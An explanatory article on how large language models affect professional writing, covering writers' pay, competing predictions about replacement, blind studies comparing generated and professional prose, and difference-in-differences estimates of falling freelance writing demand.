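# Large language models and the future of professional writing

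## What professional writers are paid for and what is claimed about their future

Professional writing is writing done for money. It includes advertising copy, news reports, novels, speeches and software manuals, as well as editing other people's writing. Large language models (LLMs) are systems that are trained on very large amounts of text and write by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and competitors such as Anthropic's Claude soon followed.

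The cheapest thing large language models supply is fluency, meaning prose that is grammatically correct, clear and well organised, whether or not its content is true, new or worth reading. Writers have always sold fluency, usually along with other things. Much of the argument about their future is about how much of what they were paid was for the prose itself.

### Kinds of paid writing

The table lists the main kinds of work. Its wage figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which puts the median for all American occupations at $50,980.

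| Work | What the buyer gets | Usual form of pay | US median wage, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and web content | Product pages, blog posts, white papers (long explanatory documents that help a company sell) | By word, hour or project; salary for in-house staff | $76,910 (all writers and authors) |
| Journalism | News, features, commentary | Salary; freelancers by story or word | $62,200 |
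| Books | A manuscript to publish | Advance and royalties | No separate figure |
| Ghostwriting | Books, speeches and articles that appear under the client's name | Project fee | No separate figure |
| Editing | Selection, correction and rewriting of others' text | Mostly salary | $77,920 |
| Technical writing | Manuals, how-to guides, product documentation | Mostly salary; freelancers by assignment | $90,390 |

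A royalty is the author's share of the money from each copy of a book sold, and an advance is a sum the publisher pays early and then recovers from the royalties. With an advance of £5,000 and a royalty of £1 a copy, the author receives no more money until the 5,001st copy sells.

The wage figures leave out the self-employed, which makes writing look better paid than it is. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely* (2025), an account of a survey by Clementine Collett. Collett says most authors cannot live on novels and depend on side work such as copywriting and translation. One person may therefore belong in several rows of the table, and a collapse in the price of web copy can end a novelist's career even if no reader prefers novels written by machines.

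How writers are paid also influences how soon a cheaper substitute affects their income. Freelancers who quote by the hour or project feel the effect at their next quote. Authors on royalties feel it only through sales, perhaps years after signing the contract. Salaried writers may keep earning the same while their work changes, until their employer reconsiders how many writers it needs.

### The tasks inside a writing job

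The writer Andrew Ti remarked that the people most certain AI can replace writers are those who "think writing is typing" (quoted in Willison 2024). In economic terms, a job is a task bundle, a set of separate tasks that one person happens to perform together, and a machine that does one of them well may do others badly or not at all. Writing can be divided into seven tasks: finding things out, judging what matters, structuring, drafting, polishing, checking, and taking responsibility for the result under a name.

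Different writers sell different parts of that list. Reporters cultivate contacts who bring them tips and interview people who may refuse to talk, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *News Analysts, Reporters, and Journalists*. They do this work before they start writing. The duties in the bureau's *Editors* range from fixing punctuation to verifying facts and deciding what to publish. Technical writers study product samples and question the designers, according to the bureau's *Technical Writers*. A ghostwriter does most of the list but leaves the last item to the client, whose name goes on the cover.

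At the other extreme, a former commercial freelancer recalls in *The end of the working writer* (2026) how an agency wanted a white paper on a technical subject for a large technology company. The freelancer asked for $20,000, and the agency agreed immediately. It supplied the slides, speeches and documents, none of which the freelancer understood, and someone there edited the draft. Other people did almost everything except the structuring and drafting, so the client was paying a very good price for fluency. Nobody involved thought the paper needed to be excellent, as long as executives without technical training could read it and grasp about 60% of the topic.

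### How an LLM writes, and which tasks it makes cheap

An LLM handles text in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every piece that could come next, based on the text so far. After "The minister declined to", the piece "comment" might get a high probability and "answer" a lower one. The program picks one of the likely pieces, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers train the model further on examples and ratings so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. The same procedure produces both true and false sentences, and they can sound equally confident.

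Large language models make structuring, drafting and polishing very cheap. *The end of the working writer* estimates that Claude, given the agency's materials and a decent prompt, would get about 70% of the way to the final white paper in 30 seconds. This is one person's guess, but that person did the work for years.

Language models can do part of the work of finding and checking facts. Current products can search the web and read long documents, so a model can collect what others have published and compare a draft against it. A model is less useful when a fact is in no document and somebody has to persuade a reluctant official to disclose it. Models also readily offer views on what matters, but how good those views are for a given client or readership has to be measured case by case. People and firms remain answerable for the result, because they are the ones a reader can sue or stop trusting.

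Economists summarise such lists with a measure called exposure, the share of a job's tasks that a language model could greatly speed up without loss of quality. If a reporter does all seven tasks and a model could greatly speed up three, the reporter's exposure is three sevenths, or about 43%. The white-paper freelancer did little besides structuring and drafting, so that freelancer's exposure is close to 100%. The measure is crude because it counts every task equally, even when one of them earns most of the fee. It also doesn't show whether the worker gains or loses. A copywriter who drafts three times as fast might take on three times the work, or clients might pay a third as much or do the drafting themselves.

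### Three claims about what happens next

**General replacement.** Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, the novelist and journalist Sean Thomas wrote in *AI is the end of writing* that "all writing is an algorithm". He reasons that every form of writing follows rules and computers are good at following rules, so every form can eventually be automated. He expects this to happen first to academic essays, fan fiction and self-published novels, then to low-level journalism, marketing copy and technical writing, then to serious journalism, genre fiction and biography, and finally to literary masterpieces. Geoff Bagwell (2026) reports in *AI has taken my job* that he had sold more than 300 short stories to women's magazines over 15 years when he learned by email that the in-house team would use AI tools instead. He predicts that "there will be no jobs left in the arts for anyone", because nobody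 will spend years learning to do what a computer does in seconds.

Many writers share the fear. Of the 258 published novelists in Collett's survey, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely. But the survey recorded only what novelists expected in early 2025, and the argument behind the fear has a gap. Thomas's rules govern how words go together on the page, so they cover drafting and structure well but barely cover finding things out. He partly admits this when he exempts memoir and travel writing because computers cannot go to war. Bagwell's story is solid evidence about short magazine fiction written to a pattern, but it is equally consistent with the next claim.

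**Low-end replacement.** John Warner, who wrote *More Than Words*, said of chatbots in classrooms that LLMs "can't kill anything worth preserving". *The end of the working writer* applies this idea to commercial writing, where most text is valued for existing and few people care how good it is. On this view, LLMs will take over white papers and search-engine blog posts, while writing that people read for its own sake will survive. Warner's reply beneath the essay is more guarded. He expects a shift from writers to "automation-assisted text producers" for the commercial material, suspects that companies may find they never needed some of it, and thinks the pressure is as likely to clarify where people are necessary as to remove them.

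"Low-quality" writing can still be well paid. The white paper, for example, cost $20,000. If a company can have something "70% as good for 10% of the cost", as the essay puts it, then the work most at risk includes some of the best-paid work a freelancer could get. Readers do not always dislike machine-written text, either. Res Obscura's *What is happening to writing?* (2026) describes an essay about AI that drew 84 million views on the social network X. The newsletter judged large parts of that essay to be obviously machine-written and concluded that "slop is well-liked".

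**Shift to expertise.** Niko McCarty, a science writer, advises threatened colleagues on the Asimov blog to "stop remixing existing material" and to go out and report what nobody has published. He observes that most science coverage condenses press releases and papers, which models do well. His advice rests on the general claim that fluent writing loses value as it becomes easier to produce, while original reporting and expertise (specialised knowledge and judgment that are rare and slow to acquire) become more valuable.

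Economists have made versions of the same argument. In a piece from the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, tentatively suggests that across work in general, routine cognitive skill may lose value relative to "judgement under uncertainty", and that the premium could go to people who frame problems, catch errors and take responsibility. The economist Johan Fourie divides academic writing into tasks and prices each one. He argues that when fluent prose is easy to produce, polish becomes a weaker guide to the quality of the underlying research.

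Even if all this is right, the gain need not go to writers. Mallazzo (2026), in *The Thinking is All That's Left*, mentions that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller published an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had written with AI, and that the newspaper's editors stood by him. The judgment in such an article is the investor's, and a ghostwriter might once have earned a fee for putting it into good English. *When Fluency Is Free*, an essay on how people choose what to read online, gives a rival account of what becomes scarce. It predicts that readers who can no longer use fluency as a sign of effort will fall back on names they already know. That would reward reputation, and an unknown expert might gain nothing.

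### What each claim predicts

Taken strictly, the three claims have different consequences for the same people.

| | General replacement | Low-end replacement | Shift to expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak freelancers | Lose work first | Lose most of their work | Lose work unless they know something rare |
| Strong freelancers | Lose work later | Keep their work | Divide: stylists lose, specialists and reporters gain |
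| Prices | Fall for nearly every kind of writing | Fall for routine content only | Fall for polish, rise for judgment and new information |
| Authors who do not use AI | Earn less, outside a small niche for avowedly human work | Earn as much as before from good books | Earn more if they report something new, less if they rework the known |

The row on strong freelancers is the most informative, but it is hard to test. Online marketplaces record ratings and past earnings, but a high rating may reflect good prose, deep knowledge or just prompt delivery. If highly rated writers lose work, that would be evidence against low-end replacement, but a proponent of the shift to expertise could still argue that those writers were valued for their style rather than their knowledge.

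Average prices can also mislead. If a marketplace has five jobs at $50 and five at $500, the average is $275. If the cheap jobs vanish, the average rises to $500 even though no writer is paid more. McCarty himself adds a complication to the last row. He expects even writers who do better work than the machines to get a smaller share of readers' attention, because they will compete with vastly more text. An author could be right to invest in original reporting and still earn less than before.

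General replacement and low-end replacement are hard to tell apart in early data. Thomas expects routine writing to be replaced early, so 2023 data showing losses only in routine writing would fit his view as well as Warner's. The two views differ on whether losses will spread to more demanding work as models improve, and most of the published data reflects models far weaker than those of late 2026.

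### Separating the effect of LLMs from everything else

Demand for writing changes for many reasons, including recessions, advertising budgets and the end of the pandemic boom in online work. Simply comparing demand before and after LLMs became available attributes all of these changes to LLMs. Researchers usually address this with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

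Suppose a marketplace lists 1,000 writing jobs a month in the year before ChatGPT and 700 a month in the year after, a fall of 30%. Photography jobs on the same site fall from 500 to 450, or 10%. If writing jobs would have fallen at the same rate as photography jobs without ChatGPT, the site would have listed 900 a month. The estimated effect of ChatGPT is therefore a loss of 200 writing jobs a month, or 20 percentage points of the 30% fall.

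The estimate depends on that "if", which researchers call the assumption of parallel trends. They check whether the two groups moved together in the years before the release, which can make the assumption more believable but can't prove it. The comparison group must also be unaffected by AI. Suppose photographers lost some work to image generators, and without any AI their jobs would have fallen by only 4%. Then the true effect on writing was 26 points, and the method has understated it. The method overstates the loss to writers if clients spend what they save on writing on extra photographs, because the comparison group then does better than it would have without AI.

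## How readers judge generated prose against professional prose

Market data can show that clients buy less writing, but not whether the text they use instead is worse. People who claim that LLMs will replace only low-end work assume that it is worse. A blind comparison tests this directly by having readers choose the better of a human text and a machine text without knowing which is which.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) is the most informative comparison of how readers judge generated and professional prose. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which makes it hard to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the results.

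### The contest

The researchers hired 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing to imitate 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words and had no time limit. For each passage, they received 20 extracts from the author's books, a description of the author's style by doctoral students of English, and a detailed summary of what should happen, based on a real passage by that author. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 human excerpts.

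The models did the same task in two ways. One was in-context prompting, which guides a model with instructions and examples in the request without changing the model. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each received the same instructions as the writers.

The other was fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts. For 30 of the authors, all living, the researchers bought the collected works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o summarise each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the original passages. Given a new summary, each copy writes the scene in its author's style. The researchers excluded the passage used for the contest task from the training data.

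The judges were the 28 writers, who never saw their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers from Britain and the United States. To judge quality, they read one human and one machine excerpt and chose the better-written one. To judge style, they also read the author's real passage and chose the closer imitation. Together they made 10,920 judgments. The figures below for prompted models are averages across the three models.

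| Question | Readers | AI won, prompted | Odds ratio | AI won, fine-tuned | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | MFA-trained | 27% | 0.13 | 58% | 1.87 |
| Which is better written? | General | 57% | 1.82 | 70% | 5.42 |
| Which is closer in style? | MFA-trained | 29% | 0.16 | 74% | 8.16 |
| Which is closer in style? | General | 51% | 1.06 | 80% | 16.65 |

Press accounts tend to quote the odds ratios, which make the result look more dramatic than it is. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. If the AI wins 74% of comparisons, the head-to-head odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.86 to 1. But the analysis enters each judgment twice, once for each excerpt, so the odds ratio is the odds that readers pick an AI excerpt (2.86) divided by the odds that they pick a human one (0.35), or roughly 8.2. The published ratios are therefore about the square of the head-to-head odds.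 Similarly, the "six- to eight-fold" preference for human writing that the paper reports among MFA-trained readers of prompted text was a little over two and a half to one in head-to-head terms.

The averages also combine models with very different results. MFA-trained readers chose GPT-4o and Gemini for quality only 19% of the time, but they chose Claude 43% of the time, with a margin of error that includes an even split. So one 2024 chatbot, with no special training, already came close to matching these writers in their peers' judgment.

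General readers slightly preferred the machine's text from the start, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.08 on the quality of prompted text, against 0.41 for the MFA-trained group. Because their tastes were so mixed, their 57% preference does not show a public consensus that the machine's text is better.

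### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' minds

Practised readers learn to spot recurring patterns in prompted prose. *Fabula* (2026), an account of building a story-writing tool with professional writers, lists complaints from earlier research: repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and predictable endings with a moral. It adds that newer models are improving.

One contest task was a scene in Han Kang's style in which a woman gives birth alone in winter. Gemini's prompted version opens with dawn light as "a brutal white gash in the belly of the night". In the fine-tuned version, "once it got dark the room was piteously cold", and the woman puts water on to boil. Another task had a man come out to his family by email and feel let down when nobody minds. GPT-4o compared the weeks that followed to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three MFA-trained judges preferred the human version, and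 one objected that GPT-4o's last line explained what the reader had just read. All three MFA-trained judges who compared the fine-tuned version with the same human excerpt preferred the fine-tuned version. Two of them praised its narrative voice, and the third found it more coherent, with a stronger ending.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning works because it removes these tics. Results from AI detectors, which estimate whether a text is machine-generated, partly support this. One detector, Pangram, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, one of the 30 fine-tuned ones (3%), and none of the human ones.

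The statistical evidence that the tics cause readers to reject generated prose is weaker. Among MFA-trained readers, a high detector score went with rejection, but the density of clichés accounted for only about 16% of that link before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards, so most of the link has some other explanation. The detector, Pangram, also scored nearly every human excerpt near 0 and nearly every prompted one near 1, so the correlation shows little more than that the experts preferred the human texts. The judges' written reasons are better evidence. The judges complained about clichés and overexplaining, but they also credited the fine-tuned texts with vocabulary and attitude that removing those faults would not supply.

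Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, compared with the $25,000 that the researchers estimate one of their writers would earn for a manuscript of that length. But the $81 covers only raw text. It excludes the work of planning a book, feeding the model one scene at a time, discarding failures and editing the rest into something coherent, which nobody in the experiment did.

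### When the writers learned what they had chosen

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reanalyzes the same expert judgments and adds a set of interviews, so it is not a replication. It counts majority verdicts, which give each pair one winner. Experts preferred the human excerpt in 82.7% of the prompted pairs and the AI excerpt in 62.2% of the fine-tuned pairs. Majority voting by itself makes the first figure higher than the 73% implied by the table above. If each reader picks the human text 73% of the time, the majority of a panel of three independent readers will pick it about 82% of the time. In the fine-tuned pairs, experts still preferred the human excerpt in 34 of 90.

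The judges' reasons for their choices help explain the gap between the two groups. The 131 general readers in this analysis praised texts that flowed and were easy to follow. One asked why the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for long sentences. Experts wrote more, quoted more, and cared about who was narrating and what purpose the imagery served.

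Twenty-one of the writers then gave interviews of about an hour. Each received 15 pairs of excerpts beforehand. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's excerpt to a colleague's. One writer was "pretty horrified" and had thought they were better at telling the difference. Another conceded that, line by line, the model was "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny". A third suspected they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and had passed over stranger, newer work. Several changed their view of what writing is for. One called it "a way of seeing or a way of thinking", which a machine's finished text cannot replace for the person who would have written it.

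These reactions are useful, but the interviewers showed people only the pairs that the AI had won. A writer who had also seen the pairs that the humans won might have been less shaken.

### Weak points in the comparison

Chakrabarty and Dhillon had creative writing students compare AI imitations of authors such as Junot Díaz and Sigrid Nunez with imitations by other students. They left out the authors' own work because judges might recognise it or find it online. Lit Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us* is therefore wrong to describe the students as preferring the AI imitations to the work of Díaz and Nunez themselves. A preference for a fine-tuned model's imitation of Díaz over a talented 28-year-old's doesn't show that readers would prefer it to Díaz's own prose.

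The writers and the models also had different preparation. The writers had 20 extracts and whatever they already knew of the author, while the fine-tuned models were trained on many books. The researchers regenerated any output that copied the original or left out part of the summary, and they used GPT-4o to fix grammar and awkward or illogical phrasing in the fine-tuned texts. They don't describe any similar editing of the human excerpts, at least one of which reached the judges with "fantasizing" misspelled. One writer admitted to treating the task partly as paid work.

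The thousands of judgments also rest on only 30 pieces of machine writing, because each fine-tuned model contributed one excerpt, which was compared with three human ones. The published margins of error account for differences between readers but not for chance variation in what a model produces. For general readers this hardly matters, because the advantage was large, and the AI won more than half the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors. The experts' 58% on quality is less secure. Its margin already runs from 52% to 64%, and accounting for the choice of texts would probably widen it. Results for single authors deserve little weight. Tony Tulathimutte's style looks hard to imitate, since the AI won only 18% of those comparisons, but they all used the same AI excerpt.

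Imitation is an odd thing to ask of professional writers, who mostly sell their own voice or a neutral one. Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*. They took ten stories of about 500 words by winners of a flash-fiction competition, reduced each to a one-sentence premise, and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise alone. The human stories were original work that had already impressed a jury. Readers who did not know the origins generally enjoyed the machine's stories more.

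The same readers often found the AI stories kitschier, but this depended on how they defined kitsch. People who defined it as sentimental or emotionally manipulative picked the AI story as kitschier in 85% of comparisons, while those who simply meant bad art did so in 32%. Klinge and colleagues trace both the enjoyment and the hollowness to training. A model that learns to predict likely words will tend towards conventional phrasing and familiar feelings, and further training on people's ratings pushes it towards whatever most people like. This would explain why a story can be pleasant to read but have nothing particular to say, and it fits the MFA experiment, in which general readers favoured prose that was easy to read.

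*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which readers identified AI poems correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated them higher than human poems for rhythm and beauty.

### Newer models and longer texts

All three models in the MFA experiment date from 2024, so its prompted results probably understate what chatbots can do now. In a quiz that the *New York Times* published in March 2026, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues, who cite it as independent support. With that many readers, chance can't explain the result, but the choice of passages might. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that the newspaper had the AI pick an existing piece of strong writing and then produce its own version. The blogger, who preferred the human passage three times out of five, thought some of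 the human samples were not especially good. When a model chooses the few human passages it is compared with, a narrow preference for its versions shows little more than rough equality.

FlowingData (2026) raised a different objection to the quiz: short, isolated passages do not need to stay coherent, and longer ones would probably favour people. The same objection applies to 450-word excerpts. A ghostwriter has to keep a voice steady for 300 pages, remember what they promised readers in chapter two and decide what to leave out. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the models they used could not do this unaided, but they think models eventually will. They also note that a person can already assemble a long work from short generated pieces.

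*AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) tested longer passages by having keen readers of fiction compare professional and AI translations of 8,000-word extracts from books. When reading closely, they preferred the human version in 522 of 772 choices, or about two thirds. When they read straight through for the experience, 19 of 30 preferred it, which could easily be chance. They often found the AI version perfectly readable and struggled to tell which was which. The plot, characters and order of events all came from the original author, so the study tested the sentences but not the storytelling. The preference was clearer in close reading, which suggests that the human advantage depended at least as much on how closely people read as on the length of the text.

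*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes experiments in which people and five current models wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The human stories scored higher overall on a set of computed coherence measures, even after the researchers gave the models a more elaborate prompt. The human stories were also less predictable word by word. Coherence scores can't replace readers' judgments, but these suggest a weakness in the models' stories that a blind test of single paragraphs would miss.

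### One good story and a hundred like it

A larger limitation of pairwise tests is that a reader who sees one machine story next to one human story cannot tell whether the machine would have written much the same story for everybody else.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 story ideas and popular human stories of 200 to 300 words from a Reddit forum where amateurs write to a shared prompt. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote stories from the same ideas. Judges read a reference story and two others, and chose the one whose narrative was closer to the reference. When the reference came from one model and the choice was between a different model's story and a human's, people picked the other model's story 91% of the time.

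The researchers extended the comparison to all ten models with an automated method that agreed with the human judges in 82% of cases. When the reference was a human story, the method rated a second human's story closer to it than a machine's story only 31% of the time. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that the strongest models converge on a kind of average story, which resembles what any one person might write but lacks the variety of what many people write. An average is closer to each of the stories that go into it than those stories are to one another, which would explain why the machine's story was usually the closer one. Telling the models what to avoid barely helped, and neither did making their word choice more random.

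*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) finds the same narrowing in popular Chinese models. Each model continued the opening of a novel several times, and the plots were closely similar, typically with a hero who sets out, beats the enemy and triumphs. Language models also draw characters' names from a small stock, a pattern that *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) aims to measure and reduce.

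Fine-tuning on individual authors might be a remedy, since a model trained on Lydia Davis should not write like one trained on Rushdie. The ten-model experiment can't show whether this works, because none of its models were fine-tuned that way. The MFA experiment didn't test whether the fiftieth scene from such a model would still seem fresh, because each author's model wrote only one excerpt.

Sameness matters more to a magazine editor, who compares many submissions and will soon notice it, than to a plumber who needs one web page and loses nothing if a thousand other plumbers have a similar one. Taste may also change with practice. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises research which found that people who use LLMs daily for writing identify machine-written non-fiction with high accuracy, while most people do little better than chance. If ordinary readers come to recognise the tics as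 the MFA-trained readers did, the preference for prompted text could shrink. But developers are also working to reduce the tics, and it is hard to say whether they will do so faster than readers learn to recognise them.

### What is left of the "low-quality" assumption

In short passages, readers sometimes prefer generated prose to professional prose. General readers mildly preferred it in 2024, when the model was given only a good prompt. Trained readers rejected most of the prompted text but preferred text generated by a different method, which cost about $81 per author. Writers who rely mainly on writing better sentences than a model are therefore in a weak position, especially when their buyers read like the general public, as most people who commission web copy or white papers do. These buyers want text that flows and is easy to follow, the same qualities that the general readers rewarded.

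This counts against the strict form of low-end replacement, because the prose that lost these comparisons came from writers whom literary magazines publish. Ghostwriting looks particularly vulnerable, since much of what a ghostwriter sells is the ability to imitate a known voice, and a client with several books in print already owns the training material. Producing a whole book that way would still take a lot of human work.

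These experiments don't weaken the case for expertise, mainly because they didn't test it. In the MFA contest, both sides worked from a summary of what had to happen, and in the kitsch study the premise came from a human story. No model had to find anything out, decide what was worth saying or get a fact right. Of the seven writing tasks, readers compared only drafting, polishing and some structuring. A novelist might fairly argue that choosing what happens is most of the art of fiction, and a reporter could make the same point about facts.

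## How much demand for freelance writing has fallen

A client who is satisfied with a model's draft has no reason to pay a freelancer for another one. The blind tests suggest that many clients will be satisfied, since most people who buy web copy read much as the general public does. Online marketplaces record every job that clients post, so they are the best place to find out how much work freelancers have lost as a result.

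### The job that never appears

In 2021, a shop owner who needed 20 product descriptions would have posted the job and a budget on a site such as Upwork or Fiverr, picked one of the freelancers who bid, waited a few days and paid on delivery. Now the owner can try the job with a chatbot first, which takes minutes and costs almost nothing. If the draft is good enough, the owner doesn't need a freelancer. If it is nearly good enough, the owner may correct it or post a smaller job for an editor. The owner posts the original job only if the draft is no good.

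In this sequence, freelancers find fewer job posts to bid on and more competitors for each, but nobody loses a contract. A writer who gets less work one month can't tell whether clients are doing their own drafting, are short of money or prefer someone else.

The effect of language models should appear in freelance markets before it appears in ordinary employment. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that employment contracts adjust slowly and that employees also answer emails, attend meetings and deal with clients, so a model that takes over one task does not eliminate the job. Freelancers, by contrast, are often hired for just that one task.

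Drafting with AI also helps freelancers, who can finish sooner and charge less, and lower prices might attract clients who could never afford a writer. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) use a simple model to compare this benefit with the loss of clients to AI. Let *a* be the share of a job's tasks that AI can do. AI reduces a freelancer's cost per job from *c* to (1 − *a*)*c*, but the potential market, *S*(*a*), shrinks as *a* rises because more clients do without a freelancer. When freelancers compete, the number of jobs each one takes on is proportional to *S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*. The researchers assume that clients leave slowly at first and faster later, so freelancers gain from better AI up to an "inflection point" and lose from every improvement after it. The model doesn't show where that point lies for writing, which has to be estimated from data.

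### The basic calculation

Nearly all the research uses difference-in-differences, in the form of a regression:

log(jobs in market *m* in week *t*) = market effect(*m*) + week effect(*t*) + β × writing(*m*) × after(*t*) + error(*m*, *t*)

The market effect is a constant for each kind of work that accounts for lasting differences in market size. The week effect accounts for anything that moves all markets together, such as Christmas or a recession. "Writing" equals 1 for the writing market and 0 for the comparison markets, and "after" equals 1 once ChatGPT is out and 0 before, so their product equals 1 only for writing jobs after the release. β is the extra change in those jobs, and the error term is whatever remains. Because the equation uses logarithms, the percentage change is e^β − 1. In the earlier example, where a site listed 700 writing jobs instead of an expected 900, β would be about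 −0.25, which is a 22% fall.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, applied this method to well over a million job posts on an unnamed global platform. They considered writing and coding prone to automation. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the two together fell by 21% relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work.

Demirci and colleagues' 2024 working paper gives a separate figure for writing, including ghostwriting, editing and proofreading, which can be recalculated from the averages it reports. The average log of weekly writing posts per country fell by 0.49, from 2.23 before the release to 1.74 after it. The drops for data entry, audio and video were 0.24, 0.07 and 0.07, an average of about 0.13. Writing therefore fell by a further 0.36, which is a 30% decline in posts relative to those three categories.

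Other versions of the calculation, which weight the comparison differently or model the counts directly, estimate that writing posts fell by between 21% and 32%. The published margins of error are probably too narrow, because the writing estimate compares one kind of work with only three others. Still, every version shows a large drop, and writing posts fell more than coding or engineering posts.

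### The early record

Four other research teams measured the same period in different ways.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the work histories of about 80,000 Upwork freelancers to compare those who wrote, edited or proofread with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less.

*"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorts jobs into 1,082 small markets by the skills clients asked for, then compares the markets closest to language models' abilities with the other markets. The affected group contains 917 of these markets, including programming, so the results apply to exposed freelance work in general and are weak evidence about writing alone.

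Qiao and colleagues studied one market at a time and used construction design as the comparison. Their writing market, "professional and business writing", is narrower than the category Demirci and colleagues used.

Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, grouped more than three million posts into 116 sets of skills. Using GPT-4o labels that they checked by hand, they classed 12 of these sets as work a language model could replace, mostly writing and translation, and 45 as unaffected.

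| Study | Platform and period | Comparison group | Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 to April 2023 | Less affected occupations | Monthly jobs per freelancer | −2% |
| | | | Monthly earnings per freelancer | −5% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed, July 2021 to July 2023 | Data entry, audio and video | New writing posts | −30% |
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed, September 2021 to August 2023 | Markets less related to language models | New posts, all exposed work | −20% |
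| | | | Value of completed contracts, all exposed work | −27% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Unnamed, January 2022 to October 2023 | Construction design | Fulfilled jobs in professional and business writing | −24% |
| | Same, from May 2022 | | Monthly jobs per freelancer in that market | −8% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, January 2021 to September 2023 | 45 unaffected skill groups | New posts for replaceable skills | −25% |

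Some papers report β itself as a percentage, which overstates large falls. For instance, Liu and colleagues report falls of 22.1% in new posts and 31.5% in contract value. The table uses the exact conversion.

These studies are less independent than they look, and the early ones may describe only two or three marketplaces. Demirci and colleagues found 2,712 skill tags on their platform and Liu and colleagues found 2,719 on theirs over almost the same months, so they probably studied the same site. The market names in Qiao and colleagues' paper match Upwork's categories, which suggests that they studied Upwork, as Hui and colleagues did. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), puts the fall in demand for writing and translation at 20% to 50%, but Teutloff and colleagues report the same range, and the two papers have two authors in common.

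Those marketplaces are global. Demirci and colleagues used posts from the 61 countries with the most jobs, and many of the freelancers on the US-based platform in Teutloff and colleagues' study live in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and eastern Europe. A writer in Manila can lose income when American clients post fewer jobs. But none of the estimates in the table separates writing in English from writing in other languages, where the models of 2023 were often weaker and local platforms may matter more.

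### Why the estimates run from 2% to 30%

Most of the spread in estimates comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose 100 writers each get one job a month, and demand then falls by 30%. Twenty writers close their accounts, and the other 80 share the remaining 70 jobs. Job posts have fallen by 30%, but the average remaining writer has lost only 12.5% of their work. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so they missed writers who had closed their accounts by then. For the same reason, they could not tell how much of the change came from clients and how much from freelancers.

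Hui and colleagues' 2% figure for jobs (a coefficient of −0.02) and 5% figure for earnings also can't be read as percentage declines. In most months most Upwork freelancers started no job, and zero has no logarithm, so Hui and colleagues used a substitute that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but not near zero. Two of their other results are easier to interpret. The chance that a writer started any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level, and writers who did find work took on about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these imply that the average writer had about 14% fewer jobs (0.90 × 0.953 = 0.86).

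Qiao and colleagues found a similar gap within a single paper. The total number of fulfilled jobs in professional and business writing fell by 24% across the market, while jobs per freelancer fell by only 8%. The total is the better guide to demand because it includes the work of freelancers who left and contains few zero values.

A count of new posts can overstate the loss of paid work, because many posts never lead to a hire. On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. If most of the posts that disappeared would never have led to a hire, writers lost less than 30% of their paid work. Counting only fulfilled jobs avoids this problem, and these fell by nearly as much.

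The choice of comparison group matters almost as much. The fall in demand for writing, calculated from the averages in Demirci and colleagues' working paper, is 22% relative to data entry alone and 34% relative to video alone. Construction design is a particularly odd comparison group. Relative to it, demand for photographers rose by 29% after ChatGPT came out. Qiao and colleagues class photography among the markets where AI made workers more productive, but it seems more likely that construction design had a bad year or photography a good one. If photography were the baseline, the fall in professional and business writing would be about 41% instead of 24%.

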